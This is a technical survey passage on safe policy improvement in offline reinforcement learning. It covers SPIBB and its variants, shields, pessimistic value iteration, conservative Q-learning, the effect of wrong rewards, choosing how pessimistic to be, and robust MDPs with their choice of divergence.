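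The guarantee is useful only when N is very large. With 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and a single reward of 1 for reaching a goal (so V_max = 1), the first term is about 573/√N. To bring it down to 0.1, the learner needs about 33 million records of every state-action pair it treats as well recorded. Laroche and colleagues used values of N from 5 to 100 in a gridworld of this size. The term is 128 when N = 20 and 57 when N = 100, but the values of any two policies can differ by at most 1. The theorem therefore gives no useful bound for these experiments, and their results have to be judged without it.

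The gridworld was a five-by-five grid in which a move went in the intended direction 75% of the time. The baseline's return was 0.4, and the best possible return was 0.6. Laroche and colleagues repeated the experiment 100,000 times with datasets of 10 to 10,000 trajectories, and reported the average return over all runs and over the worst 1%. Ordinary learning on the estimated model beat the baseline on average but sometimes produced disastrous policies, even with large datasets, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data. The relaxed variant of SPIBB stayed above the baseline even in its worst 1% of runs. The standard version did nearly as well, falling slightly below the baseline only with a low N and ten trajectories.

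Two other pessimistic methods did worse. One chose the policy with the highest worst-case return over a set of plausible models. Its policies kept the agent in the middle of the grid, where records were plentiful, and never took it to the goal. The other subtracted κ/√n from the reward of each state-action pair with n records. At κ = 0.003 it matched SPIBB on average, though some runs on small datasets were very bad. At 0.002 the penalty made almost no difference, and at 0.004 the learned policy avoided the goal. When SPIBB is too cautious, it returns the baseline policy, which at least reaches the goal some of the time.

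On randomly generated MDPs, the benefit of SPIBB depended on how good the baseline was. When the baseline was only slightly better than acting at random, almost any method improved on it, and SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. When the baseline was 90% of the way from random to optimal, Laroche and colleagues judged only the SPIBB methods safe in the worst 1% of runs. The relaxed variant, which has no guarantee, was often safer and better than the standard version, which has one. This is probably because a competent baseline usually takes its worse actions rarely, so dropping a rare action that looks bad is usually right. When the data came from a random policy instead, the standard version did slightly better.

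These experiments support copying the baseline where records are few, but they do not show how to choose N for a new problem. Laroche and colleagues could compare settings over many thousands of runs because they knew the true environment. A hospital has only one dataset and can't find out which N would have been safe.

### Softer rules and tighter bounds

A fixed threshold treats a pair with N − 1 records very differently from one with N + 1. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) removes this jump by letting the new policy depart from the baseline everywhere, but by less where the estimates are more uncertain. On random MDPs, this improved both average returns and safety. The new policies fell slightly below the baseline only when the baseline was very good and the data held fewer than 20 trajectories. The versions that did well in practice update the policy many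 times, and their theoretical guarantees are weaker than those for the versions that update it once.

SPIBB can also copy a baseline estimated from the records, as Galesloot and colleagues do, following *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*. The estimated probability of an action is its share of the records in that state, or equal across actions if the state has no records. The estimate is poor in states with few visits, which is also where SPIBB relies on it most. For example, if doctors split evenly between two treatments and a state has only two records, there is a 50% chance that both show the same treatment, and the estimated baseline then never uses the other one there.

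*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) proves a tighter bound without changing the algorithm or its policies. The original bound includes the term 2^|S| to allow for the possibility that any action could lead to any state. The new proof avoids this term by breaking each transition into a chain of yes-or-no outcomes (whether the next state is the first on a list, if not, whether it is the second, and so on). This requires extra states, but only in the proof. The required number of records then grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of roughly in proportion to it. In the example with 25 states, the tighter of the paper's two bounds cuts N from 33 million to about 13 million. With 1,000 states, it cuts N from about 900 million to 22 million.

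*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) bounds the loss by the number of state-action pairs with at least N records, so the bound does not depend on the total number of states and actions. Bounds that use the observed variance can help when outcomes vary little. But with few observations they are worse than Hoeffding's inequality, as *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) points out, and having few observations is the usual difficulty.

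Knowledge about the environment can reduce the data needed by more than better statistics can. If every move in a gridworld has the same chance of slipping, records from all squares can help to estimate it. Engelen and colleagues pool the records of all state-action pairs known to share the same probabilities, and they discard actions that could not be optimal under any possible probabilities. On some benchmarks, each technique reached the same performance with about a hundredth of the data. However, pooling also means that one bad estimate affects many pairs. In three of their five environments, the worst runs did worse than the behaviour policy, and by a wider margin than with standard SPIBB. Raising N from 200 to 1,000 on a rock-paper-scissors game reduced these losses and cut the permitted slack from about 41 to 19, close to the 1/√N rate in the theorem.

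### Maximising the worst-case difference

SPIBB decides in advance where the policy may change. Petrik and colleagues leave this decision to the optimisation. They start with an ambiguity set of models around the estimated transition probabilities. Write J_M(π) for the return of policy π in model M. The learner chooses the policy π′ that maximises

min over M in the set of [J_M(π′) − J_M(π_b)].

If the true environment is in the set, π′ cannot be worse than the baseline:

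J(π′) − J(π_b) ≥ min_M [J_M(π′) − J_M(π_b)]

≥ min_M [J_M(π_b) − J_M(π_b)] = 0.

The first line holds because the true environment is one of the models. The second holds because π_b is a candidate, so the best policy's worst case is at least as good as the baseline's, which is zero. If the set contains the true environment with probability at least 1 − δ, this gives safe policy improvement with no slack. Enlarging the set preserves the guarantee, but it can leave the baseline as the only policy with a worst case of at least zero.

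This criterion is a form of worst-case regret, with the baseline's return in place of the best possible return. It can accept good policies that a comparison of separate bounds would reject. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, both policies pass through an uncertain state and act identically there. The baseline returns 10 in one model and −10 in the other, while the new policy returns 11 and −9. Comparing separate bounds rejects the new policy because its lowest return, −9, is below the baseline's highest, 10. The same test would reject the baseline when compared with itself. The worst-case difference accepts the new policy because it is better by 1 in both models.

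As with other forms of worst-case regret, the best choice may have to be random. In another example, each of two actions has a worst-case gain of zero over the baseline, while choosing between them by coin toss gains 0.5 on average in both models.

Petrik and colleagues prove that even finding the worst-case difference in return between one given policy and the baseline is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. It requires finding a single model in which the new policy does badly and the baseline does well, although the two may pass through the same states. The problem becomes tractable if the outcomes of the baseline's own actions are known exactly, because the baseline's return is then the same in every model. They assume this in their practical algorithm because the baseline usually generated the data.

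In a simulated battery-trading problem, their algorithm gave the best results in most cases, although they averaged only five runs. The problem suits the method because the battery's physics is known and only the movements between ten price levels are uncertain. Laroche and colleagues object that the approximation has no safety proof of its own. If the baseline has some chance of taking each action, the approximation ignores all uncertainty and is the same as ordinary learning on the estimated model.

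Later algorithms apply the same criterion to problems too large for tables of states. In 2022, Cheng, Xie and colleagues proposed one in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm trains the policy against a value function that fits the data reasonably well but makes the policy look as bad as possible relative to the behaviour policy. They call this relative pessimism. They prove that, given enough data and suitable function classes, the learned policy does at least about as well as the behaviour policy over a wide range of settings for the degree of pessimism. As in the two-line proof, this holds because the behaviour policy always scores zero against itself.

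Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues extended the idea in 2023 in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They train a model of the environment instead of the value function, and the comparison policy need not be the one that produced the data. The new policy is guaranteed to do no worse than the comparison policy even if the data do not cover the comparison policy, as long as the algorithm can represent it. Poor coverage does make improvement less likely. This method would suit a hospital that wants to learn from another hospital's records without falling below its own standard.

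### Adding a list of unsafe states

All these methods compare average returns, so a policy can pass even if it causes the same disasters as the baseline. Galesloot and colleagues add a shield to SPIBB that forbids certain actions in certain states. Besides the dataset, they need to know which states are unsafe, which states count as reaching the target, and which transitions are possible. They do not need the transition probabilities.

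They first use Hoeffding's inequality to compute an interval for each transition probability. For every state-action pair, they then calculate the chance of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, assuming the worst probabilities within the intervals and the safest actions afterwards. The shield forbids the action unless this chance exceeds 1 − θ, where θ is the permitted risk. The baseline may use forbidden actions too, so they divide those actions' probability equally among the permitted ones. Finally, they run SPIBB from this shielded baseline.

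With probability at least 1 − δ, every action the shield permits leaves at least a 1 − θ chance of reaching the target safely. The original baseline therefore no longer has to be safe. However, the guarantee assumes that the safest actions are taken from then on, and the learned policy may not take them. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of disaster and otherwise returns to the same state, from which a safe exit is available. With θ = 0.2, the shield permits this action every time, but a policy that takes it ten times in a row has a 65% chance of disaster. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that their shield ignores past risk, and say they accept this to keep the calculation tractable.

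*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a stronger result for another shield learned from sampled transitions. On the learned model, this shield permits all safe policies and no others. It also protects a learner that is still interacting with the environment.

Galesloot and colleagues ran each method 1,000 times on four simulated problems. Shielding improved average returns and especially the worst 1% of runs, with the largest gains on small datasets. On a simplified Pacman game with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs had a higher average return than the unshielded runs as a whole, at every dataset size. Part of the gain must come from the extra information, since the unshielded methods had no list of unsafe states.

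The shield also has drawbacks. On Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, policies learned from small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The theorem assumes that every state has at least one action that meets the threshold. Where none does, the method permits the actions that come closest, and the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. The improvement guarantee is relative to the shielded baseline, which may earn less reward than the original if some forbidden actions had high returns.

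The threshold is also hard to set. With few records, the intervals are wide and the shield blocks many actions. As records accumulate, more actions pass the same threshold, including some worse than those already permitted. On some benchmarks, the shielded baseline's return therefore fell as the dataset grew.

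## Do conservative offline learning algorithms keep the guarantee?

SPIBB and related algorithms count how often each state-action pair occurs in the data. In many real problems, almost no state occurs twice. For example, two patients rarely share the same blood pressure, lactate and drug doses. The learner then has to estimate the value of a new state from similar ones in the data, and it needs a form of pessimism that applies to those estimates. Several algorithms have such a form of pessimism and a proof that it works, but the neural network versions used in practice rarely satisfy the proof's assumptions.

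### Subtracting a penalty at every step

The simplest many-step method is the pessimistic value iteration of Jin and colleagues. It works backwards from the last of H decisions, with rewards between 0 and 1. At each step h, the learner does the following:

1. For every state-action pair, estimate the immediate reward plus the value already computed for the next state.
2. Subtract a penalty Γ_h(s, a) that is at least as large as the likely error in this estimate.
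3. Clip the result so that it lies between zero and the most reward still obtainable.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result, and use that result as the state's value when moving back to the previous step.

The last instruction makes caution about later decisions affect earlier ones. Suppose a patient receives treatment 1 or 2, then a follow-up drug, and the only goal is survival. There are 1,000 records for each first treatment. After treatment 1, doctors always gave the same drug, and 60% of patients survived. After treatment 2, they gave drug X to 990 patients, of whom 50% survived, and drug Y to ten, of whom 80% survived. A greedy learner chooses treatment 2 followed by Y.

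With a penalty of 1.6/√n, which is about 0.05 for 1,000 records and 0.51 for ten, treatment 1 scores 0.60 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.50. Treatment 2 scores 0.40 if X follows and 0.24 if Y follows, so the pessimistic learner chooses treatment 1. Both first treatments have the same number of records, so a penalty on the first decision alone would have lowered their scores equally.

If the penalties cover the estimation errors at all state-action pairs and steps at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, then with that probability the learned policy π̂ satisfies

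J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2 × Σ_h E_π[Γ_h(s_h, a_h)].

The expectation is over the states and actions that the comparator π visits, so penalties elsewhere do not affect the bound. In the example, the learner can do at most 2 × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.20 worse than treatment 1. Jin and colleagues state the theorem for the best policy, and Jiang and Xie give it for any comparator. When the comparator is the baseline, the theorem guarantees safe policy improvement with slack equal to the right-hand side. That slack shrinks as data accumulate, because the baseline's own records cover the states and actions it visits.

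To handle many states, Jin and colleagues assume a linear MDP. Each state-action pair has a known description of d numbers, and both the expected reward and the transition probabilities are linear in them. The penalty is small wherever the data contain many records with similar descriptions, even if the exact pair never occurred. When the data cover the best policy well, the loss is of order d^(3/2)H²/√K for K recorded trajectories of H decisions each, up to a logarithmic factor. Doubling H therefore requires about 16 times as many trajectories for the same bound.

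Part of this loss is unavoidable. For every algorithm, Jin and colleagues construct a linear MDP and a dataset on which the expected loss is at least a constant fraction of the summed penalties divided by a scaling factor of order dH. A better algorithm could therefore improve the worst-case guarantee by at most roughly that factor.

### Keeping every value function that fits the data

Few real problems are linear MDPs. A more general approach starts from a class of candidate value functions, such as all the functions that a neural network of a given size can represent. Proofs usually make two assumptions about this class. Realizability means that it contains the true value function. Bellman completeness means that the backup of any candidate is also a candidate, where the backup is the expected sum of the reward and γ times the candidate's value for the next state.

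Realizability alone is not enough, even with unlimited data. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that can be illustrated with two states. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and there are no rewards, so both true values are zero. The candidates give state 1 a value of w and state 2 a value of 2w, so they include the true values at w = 0. Starting from w = 1 with γ = 0.99, a backup gives both states a value of 1.98. No candidate gives the two states the same non-zero value, so the learner fits the closest one, which has w = 1.188 if both states are equally common in the data. Each further round multiplies w by 1.188, so w exceeds 31 after 20 rounds.

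A larger network does not reliably solve this. Adding functions to the class can't remove the true value function, so it preserves realizability. But it can break completeness, which requires the class to also contain the backup of each added function. Che therefore describes completeness as a less desirable assumption than realizability.

Version-space pessimism uses a class of candidate value functions without needing an error bound for each state-action pair. For each policy, the learner discards the candidates that are inconsistent with the data and takes the lowest starting value among the rest. It then chooses the policy whose lowest value is highest.

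To test a candidate value function for consistency, the learner computes the squared difference between the candidate's value for a recorded pair and a target, which is the reward plus γ times the candidate's value for the next recorded state. It then subtracts the smallest squared error that any function in the class achieves when predicting the same targets. This corrects for chance, since even the true value function fails to match individual outcomes. For example, if an action leads equally often to states worth 0 and 1, its correct value (ignoring discounting) is 0.5, and the squared difference is 0.25 every time. Without the subtraction, a wrong candidate that gives all next states similar values can have a smaller error than the true value function.

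Jiang and Xie prove that the loss against a comparator π is then at most of order

[V_max / (1 − γ)] × √( C(π) ln(|F||Π|/δ) / n ),

where |F| and |Π| are the numbers of candidate value functions and policies. The proof needs realizability for every policy, so that no lower bound is too high. It needs completeness and coverage only for the comparator, so that its bound is not too low. This is the same division as in the bandit, where all the bounds had to be valid but only one had to be tight. If the baseline produced the data and is also the comparator, C is 1.

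The learner can apply the same idea to models of the environment. It keeps every transition model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and scores each policy by its lowest return under any of them. This is a robust MDP with an ambiguity set built from data, and Jiang and Xie give a similar guarantee for it.

### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou, Tucker and Levine introduced conservative Q-learning (CQL) in 2020, and it has become a standard point of comparison. It neither computes an error bound nor keeps a set of candidates. In the form that *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* analyses, it selects the single function f that minimises

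λ × average[ f(s) − f(s, a) ] + average[ ( f(s, a) − backup of f at (s, a) )² ],

where both averages run over the recorded pairs. The second term asks for consistency with the data. In the first, f(s, a) is the estimated value of the recorded action, and f(s) is the highest value obtainable in that state by any mix of actions, after subtracting α times the mix's KL divergence from a reference policy.

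Suppose α is zero, the recorded action has an estimated value of 5, and an unrecorded one has an estimated value of 9. The first term is then 9 − 5 = 4. Lowering the unrecorded action's value to 6 reduces the term to 1. The data contain no outcome for that action, so only earlier states whose values depend on this one limit the reduction. A larger λ pushes such estimates down more strongly. Because backups pass f(s) to earlier steps, reducing the gap at every step also lowers the estimated value at the start.

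The original paper proved that, for problems small enough to tabulate, the estimated value of the learned policy is a lower bound on its true value if the weight on the first term is large enough. It also bounded how far the learned policy can fall below the behaviour policy. As in the SPIBB theorem, this bound is an allowance for error minus the predicted improvement. Neither result settled what happens when a function class has to generalise between states.

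CQL estimates only the best policy's value function, written Q\*, whereas version-space pessimism uses candidate value functions for every policy. The 2026 analysis first shows that no algorithm can always learn a good policy from a reasonable number of records, even if the function class contains Q\* and is Bellman complete, and the data cover the best policy with a coefficient of about 2.

In the counterexample, the learner first chooses between two actions. One gives an average reward of 0.5 and leads to some state in group A. The other gives slightly more, 0.5 + Δ, and leads to some state in group B. In the final step, the data contain only one action, z, which gives a reward of 1 after group B and 0 after group A. After group A, one of two unrecorded actions also gives a reward of 1 and the other gives −2, and nothing in the data distinguishes them. The best policy takes the action that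 leads to group B and then takes z.

Q\* is calculated using the best final action, recorded or not, so it gives every state in both groups a value of 1. The learner therefore can't use it to tell which first action leads to B. It must either detect the small difference in the first reward, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² records, or have enough records for the same intermediate state to appear twice. With Δ = 0.01 and at least 100 million states, the learner needs roughly 10,000 records. With far fewer, it can do little better than guess, and a wrong guess lowers the policy's value by 1 + Δ, however small Δ is. Assuming realizability for every policy would remove the problem, because a value function for "always finish with z" would have to differ between A and B.

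The same paper then proves a guarantee for CQL when α is above zero. The KL term makes the best mix of actions in each state unique, and the mix changes gradually as the values change, so a small error can't switch the policy from one action to another. The proof also requires the distribution of states at each step of the data to match the one that the previous step's records lead to. With the best choice of λ, the loss is of order

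(H⁴/α²) × √( H³ C ln(|F||G|/δ) / n ),

where G is the class that contains the backups and C is the coefficient of the best policy. The best λ depends on C, which the learner does not know.

This loss is measured in return minus the KL penalty, but the result still implies safe improvement when the reference is the baseline. The baseline then has no KL penalty, so the best penalised return is at least J(π_b). The learned policy's true return is at least its penalised return, so CQL can fall below the baseline by at most the loss in the theorem. However, reducing that loss to 1, out of a possible return of 10, takes about 200 billion records with ten steps, α = 1 and C = 2, ignoring constants and the logarithm.

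### What neural networks break

Pessimistic value iteration can use a neural network in place of linear regression, but it still needs a penalty that bounds the network's error at every state-action pair. No general method provides one. Jiang and Xie describe a common substitute, which treats the outputs of the network's last layer as fixed features and applies the linear formula to them. The theorem does not cover this substitute because the network learned those features from the same data.

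Another substitute is an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, use ensembles to model the environment in robot-control tasks. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the models are uncertain about the next state. MOReL treats a state-action pair on which the models disagree strongly as leading to a permanent state with very low reward. Both methods let the learner plan many steps ahead in the model and still avoid places where the model is unreliable. But if all the networks extrapolate in the same wrong way and predict that an untried dose is harmless, the penalty is close to zero, and Jin and colleagues' bound no longer holds.

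Version-space pessimism does not need an error bound for each pair, but it is hard to compute. The learner has to find the lowest-valued function among those consistent with the data, and the test for consistency contains a second optimisation in the opposite direction, which makes the problem difficult to tune with neural networks. Jiang and Xie point out that practical versions, including the adversarially trained actor-critic of Cheng, Xie and colleagues, use ordinary backups instead. In a problem with a fixed number of steps, these backups compute the later values before the earlier ones, so pessimism about the starting value has little influence on the later values.

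Many practical algorithms use a third approach, which penalises the new policy for choosing actions that the behaviour policy rarely took. This controls which actions the policy takes in each state, but not which states it reaches. Modest departures from the behaviour policy at each step multiply over a long sequence, as importance weights do, so the new policy may still reach states with almost no records.

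The proofs therefore say little about how safe these algorithms are with neural networks, and the case for them rests mainly on experiments.

### Good behaviour from the wrong rewards

The experiments in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) complicate the interpretation of all the others. The researchers trained about 16,000 agents, many on deliberately wrong rewards. They replaced every recorded reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or its negative. They tested five algorithms: the actor-critic of Cheng, Xie and colleagues (ATAC), a related method with a proof of pessimism (PSPI), CQL, implicit Q-learning (IQL), and a decision transformer, which predicts actions from a requested return.

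The first set of tasks used 15 datasets from D4RL, a benchmark of simulated robots. Its hopper and walker2d robots have to move forward without falling, and a fall ends the run, but no such failure ends a run for its halfcheetah robot. For each combination, Li and colleagues trained with ten random seeds and ran each final policy for 50 episodes.

On the hopper datasets, ATAC agents trained on wrong rewards often did much better than both the behaviour policy and plain imitation, and sometimes beat agents trained on the true reward. They stayed upright longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged this. ATAC and PSPI generally did well on the datasets where longer runs had earned higher returns. CQL and IQL were less reliable, and CQL mostly failed on the non-expert walker2d datasets. On the expert datasets for walker2d and halfcheetah, all five algorithms could reach expert performance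 with wrong rewards.

The effect had limits. In halfcheetah, where every run in the data lasts 1,000 steps, agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. Agents also needed the true reward on datasets that mixed the behaviour of many policies, because they could stay within that data by behaving either well or badly.

Li and colleagues attribute these results to pessimism combined with how people collect data. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximises the recorded reward subject to the constraint that its path stays within the states and actions in the data. They call this tendency a survival instinct and show that ATAC, PSPI, MOPO and MOReL all have it.

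Pessimism can keep a robot upright even when its rewards are reversed. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, γ is 0.99, and the reversed reward for hopping is −0.5 per step, then hopping forever is worth −50. When training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the final transitions of hopper and walker2d runs, so a fall led outside the data. A fully pessimistic learner keeps hopping because it assumes that falling leads to the worst possible reward, −1 per step forever, which is worth −100.

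Pessimism explains only why the robot stays within the data, and whether this is good depends on what the data contain. When a fall ends a recorded run, long runs are mostly good ones, and a policy that keeps to familiar states also stays upright. Li and colleagues call this a positive data bias. This bias does not require expert data, since agents trained with wrong rewards on hopper data from a random policy also did well.

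Li and colleagues found a similar pattern on 15 robot-arm tasks from another benchmark, Meta-World. Each dataset had ten successful demonstrations and 100 noisier ones, and unsuccessful runs stopped after 500 steps. ATAC and PSPI trained with wrong rewards generally matched or beat imitation. In a separate safety benchmark, they deleted all transitions that incurred a safety cost, then trained ordinary ATAC and PSPI agents. These agents performed about as well as the best specialised safe-learning algorithm for each task, and usually had low costs, except on tasks that involved moving in a circle.

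The safety in these experiments came largely from the choice of which situations to include in the data. Li and colleagues warn that data could also be biased in the wrong direction, and then even the correct reward may not produce good behaviour. For example, hospital records might stop when a patient recovers and goes home, but continue for days when a patient stays severely ill. If the learner treats whatever follows the end of a record as unknown, pessimism favours keeping patients in intensive care. The analyst can prevent this error by marking discharge as a good outcome, but other gaps in records are harder to notice.

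The results also make a high benchmark score harder to interpret, because an agent may earn one by learning from the reward or merely by staying within well-chosen data. Li and colleagues suggest also training on the three wrong rewards and measuring the data bias, which is the best achievable return divided by the gap between that return and the lowest of the three results. If the best return is 100 and the worst agent trained on wrong rewards earns 90, the data bias is 100/10 = 10. If that agent earns 50, the bias is 100/50 = 2. More varied data can lower the bias, and so may make a learner more dependent on having the right reward.

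### Choosing how pessimistic to be

Benchmark scores also depend on how strong researchers make the penalty. In theory, the permitted chance of failure determines its strength, but the resulting penalty is usually far too large in practice, so users choose a smaller one. Small differences can matter a great deal. In the gridworld of Laroche and colleagues, a slight increase made a useful penalty strong enough to keep the policy away from the goal.

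Training policies with several settings and trying each in the real environment is an easy way to choose a setting, but it gives up the main benefit of offline learning. A hospital that tested 20 settings on 100 patients each would expose 2,000 patients to policies without any guarantee. The best policy's test result would also be too optimistic, because of the same selection bias that pessimism is meant to correct. If every policy had a true survival rate of 60%, the best of the 20 would on average appear about nine percentage points better than it was.

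*A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how researchers tune algorithms with online evaluations they do not report. It cites Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, who tracked how each algorithm's performance changed with the number of online evaluations and concluded that imitation beat all the offline learning methods they compared. An algorithm that looks better than imitation after extensive online tuning may therefore offer no advantage to someone who can't tune it that way.

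The alternative is to choose a policy using only old data, but this requires estimating each policy's return, which is the original problem again. The estimators also have their own settings, and *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that researchers tune these online too. Jiang and Xie report a proof that realizability and ordinary coverage are not enough to estimate a policy's return accurately from a feasible amount of data.

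They also describe a partial solution for choosing between two candidate value functions. The learner groups two state-action pairs together if the first candidate gives them nearly equal values and the second candidate does too. It then checks each candidate against the records in each group. With values between 0 and 1 and intervals of 0.05, there are at most 20 × 20 = 400 groups, however many states the problem has. But the data must cover the simplified problem that the grouping creates, and it is hard to tell in advance whether they do.

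Recent experiments suggest that offline tuning can still be useful. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* compared its offline tuning method, TOReL, with an algorithm that tried settings online. The online algorithm needed a significant amount of interaction to reliably identify good settings. TOReL worked particularly well with ReBRAC, a method that penalises departures from the recorded actions.

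*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) used a simpler rule to rank policies that decide how long buses should wait at stops. It trained policies with different settings, ranked them by the average value that each policy's own value network predicted at the end of training, and then tested each one in 100 simulated episodes. The predictions tended to be too low, whereas in offline learning they are usually too high. But this ranking would be a poor way to choose the strength of pessimism, because a weaker penalty raises the predicted values whether or not it improves the policy.

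The best strength of pessimism may also depend on the later task, which the offline data don't identify. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a pool of 100 policies offline for simulated robots. Before the later task was known, it selected one optimistic and one pessimistic policy, then trained each for another 100,000 steps online. The pessimistic policy could do better when the later task was close to the offline data, and the optimistic one could adapt better when the task was new. No offline tuning method could have made the right choice in both cases, because the offline data were the same.

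## What do ambiguity sets protect against?

Offline data cannot show how a later environment will differ from the one that produced them. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) leaves that question to the designer, who chooses the ambiguity set of models over which to take the worst case:

maximise over π: min over P in the set of J_P(π).

Here J_P(π) is the return of π in model P. The set usually contains every model within some distance (the radius) of a nominal model, which normally comes from data. A robust MDP is an MDP with an ambiguity set in place of its transition probabilities. Some sets contain possible reward functions instead.

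### A separate worst case for each state and action

The robust Bellman equation replaces the expected value of the next state in an ordinary backup with the lowest expected value in the set:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) V(s′),

where 𝒫(s, a) is the set of next-state distributions for action a in state s, and V(s′) is the highest Q-value in state s′.

Suppose a treatment ends in recovery, worth 1, or in failure, worth 0, and the nominal probability of failure is 0.10. The total variation distance between two distributions is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. In the worst model within a total-variation radius of 0.05, 0.05 of probability moves from recovery to failure, so the probability of failure rises to 0.15 and the value of the treatment falls from 0.90 to 0.85. The planner then uses the lower value to evaluate earlier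 decisions that lead to this treatment.

The equation relies on rectangularity, the assumption that the transition probabilities at each state-action pair can be at their worst regardless of those at other pairs. Without this assumption, the worst model for one state might rule out the worst model for another, and the learner could no longer work backwards one state at a time. But real changes often have a common cause. A more resistant pathogen might make one drug less effective and leave another as good as before. A rectangular set allows both drugs to get worse at once, and such separate worst cases accumulate over a long horizon.

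*Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and Si, 2026) also studies a weaker form, S-rectangularity, in which all the actions in a state share one budget. With two treatments that both have a nominal failure rate of 0.10, a radius of 0.05 lets the adversary raise the two rates by a total of 0.10. It can add all of that to one treatment, so a policy that always uses the same treatment has a worst-case failure rate of 0.20. Tossing a coin for each patient lowers the worst case to 0.15, because only half of the patients get the treatment that became worse. When each treatment has its own set, the adversary can raise both rates to 0.15, and the coin toss gains nothing.

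### How the distance changes the worst case

Three other distances are common. The KL divergence averages log(q/p) under the altered distribution q, where p is the nominal one. The chi-squared divergence averages (q/p − 1)² under p. The Wasserstein distance is the lowest cost of moving the probability, when moving it to a more distant outcome costs more. With a radius of 0.05 in each case, the worst-case probability of failure is as follows:

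| Distance | Nominal 0.10 | Nominal 0.001 | Nominal 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.15 | 0.051 | 0.05 |
| Wasserstein, outcomes 1 unit apart | 0.15 | 0.051 | 0.05 |
| Chi-squared | 0.167 | 0.008 | 0 |
| KL | 0.207 | 0.023 | 0 |

Whether a radius of 0.05 is large or small therefore depends on the divergence and on how common the failure is. The KL set allows the largest increase for the common failure, but total variation allows more than twice as much as KL for the rare one.

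The difference in the last column remains whatever the radius. KL and chi-squared both depend on the ratio q/p, which is infinite if an outcome has positive probability under q and none under p. Distributions in a KL set therefore never give positive probability to an outcome whose nominal probability is zero, as is explicit in Lu and colleagues' definitions, while some distributions in a total-variation set of any positive radius do. This matters most when the nominal model is estimated from few records. A complication that affects 1% of patients has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 records, and every distribution in a KL set around the estimated model would then give it zero probability.

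Total variation has the opposite weakness because it treats a move of probability to any other state as equally large. The set therefore allows a stable patient's probability of dying within the hour to rise by as much as the probability of getting slightly worse. A Wasserstein set can restrict moves to distant states more tightly. If the slightly worse state is 0.1 units away and death is 1 unit away, a radius of 0.05 allows half of the probability to move to the first or 5% to the second. The designer has to supply these distances, and patients' conditions have no obvious scale.

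The choice of distance can also reverse a decision. Suppose a second treatment has always led to a partial recovery worth 0.88. With total variation, 5% of its patients can end in failure, so its value is 0.836, and the first treatment is better at 0.85. With KL, the second treatment stays at 0.88, because its nominal model gives every other outcome zero probability, while the first drops to 0.793. Using a KL set therefore favours treatments with no recorded failures, even if there are only three records.

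For KL, the learner can find the worst case without searching over distributions. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, use a standard dual formula. For radius ρ,

min over q of E_q[V] = max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ log E_p[exp(−V/λ)] − λρ }.

This leaves only one number, λ, to optimise. For the first treatment, the best λ is about 1.17, which gives the value of 0.793. The worst distribution multiplies each outcome's nominal probability by exp(−V/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one. For this treatment, the odds of failure become about 2.3 times as high. An outcome with a nominal probability of zero stays at zero.

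When the KL radius ρ is large enough, the worst case depends only on which outcomes are possible under the nominal model, not on their probabilities. Wang and colleagues show that once ρ reaches log(1/p), where p is the smallest positive transition probability, the worst case puts all the probability on the worst possible next state. If a treatment has a nominal failure probability of 0.10, the learner plans as if it always fails once ρ reaches 2.3 nats.

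### Sampling error and a changed world

The same formula serves two purposes that need different justifications. One is to allow for sampling error. With 738 records of the first treatment, the estimated failure rate is within 0.05 of the true rate with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality, so a total-variation radius of 0.05 covers the error. With 73,800 records, a radius of 0.005 is enough. In a full MDP, if the radii cover the errors at all state-action pairs at once with probability 1 − δ, the policy's worst-case return is a lower confidence bound on its true return, as in conservative offline learning.

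The other purpose of an ambiguity set is to protect against changes in the environment, using a radius that stays fixed however much data there is. If the new transition probabilities are within that radius, the return is at least the worst-case value, but there is no confidence level for whether they will be.

Suppose two hospitals have identical records and a true failure rate of 0.10. Next year, a new pathogen raises the rate to 0.12 in one hospital and 0.40 in the other. The first hospital needs a radius of only 0.02, but the second needs 0.30. Any rule that computes a radius from the old records gives both hospitals the same radius, and a million more records from before the change would not help.

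Evidence about the radius has to come from observed changes. If failure rates at ten hospitals are all within 0.05 of one another, a radius of 0.05 is a reasonable choice for an eleventh that resembles them. Data from the first ten alone can't establish that resemblance, so someone has to judge it using what they know about the eleventh.

A designer who wants to cover both estimation error and distribution shift can add the two radii if they are measured in total variation. If the estimate is within 0.05 of the old distribution, and the new distribution is within 0.05 of the old one, then the new distribution is within 0.10 of the estimate. KL radii cannot be added this way.

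### The sets behind common offline algorithms

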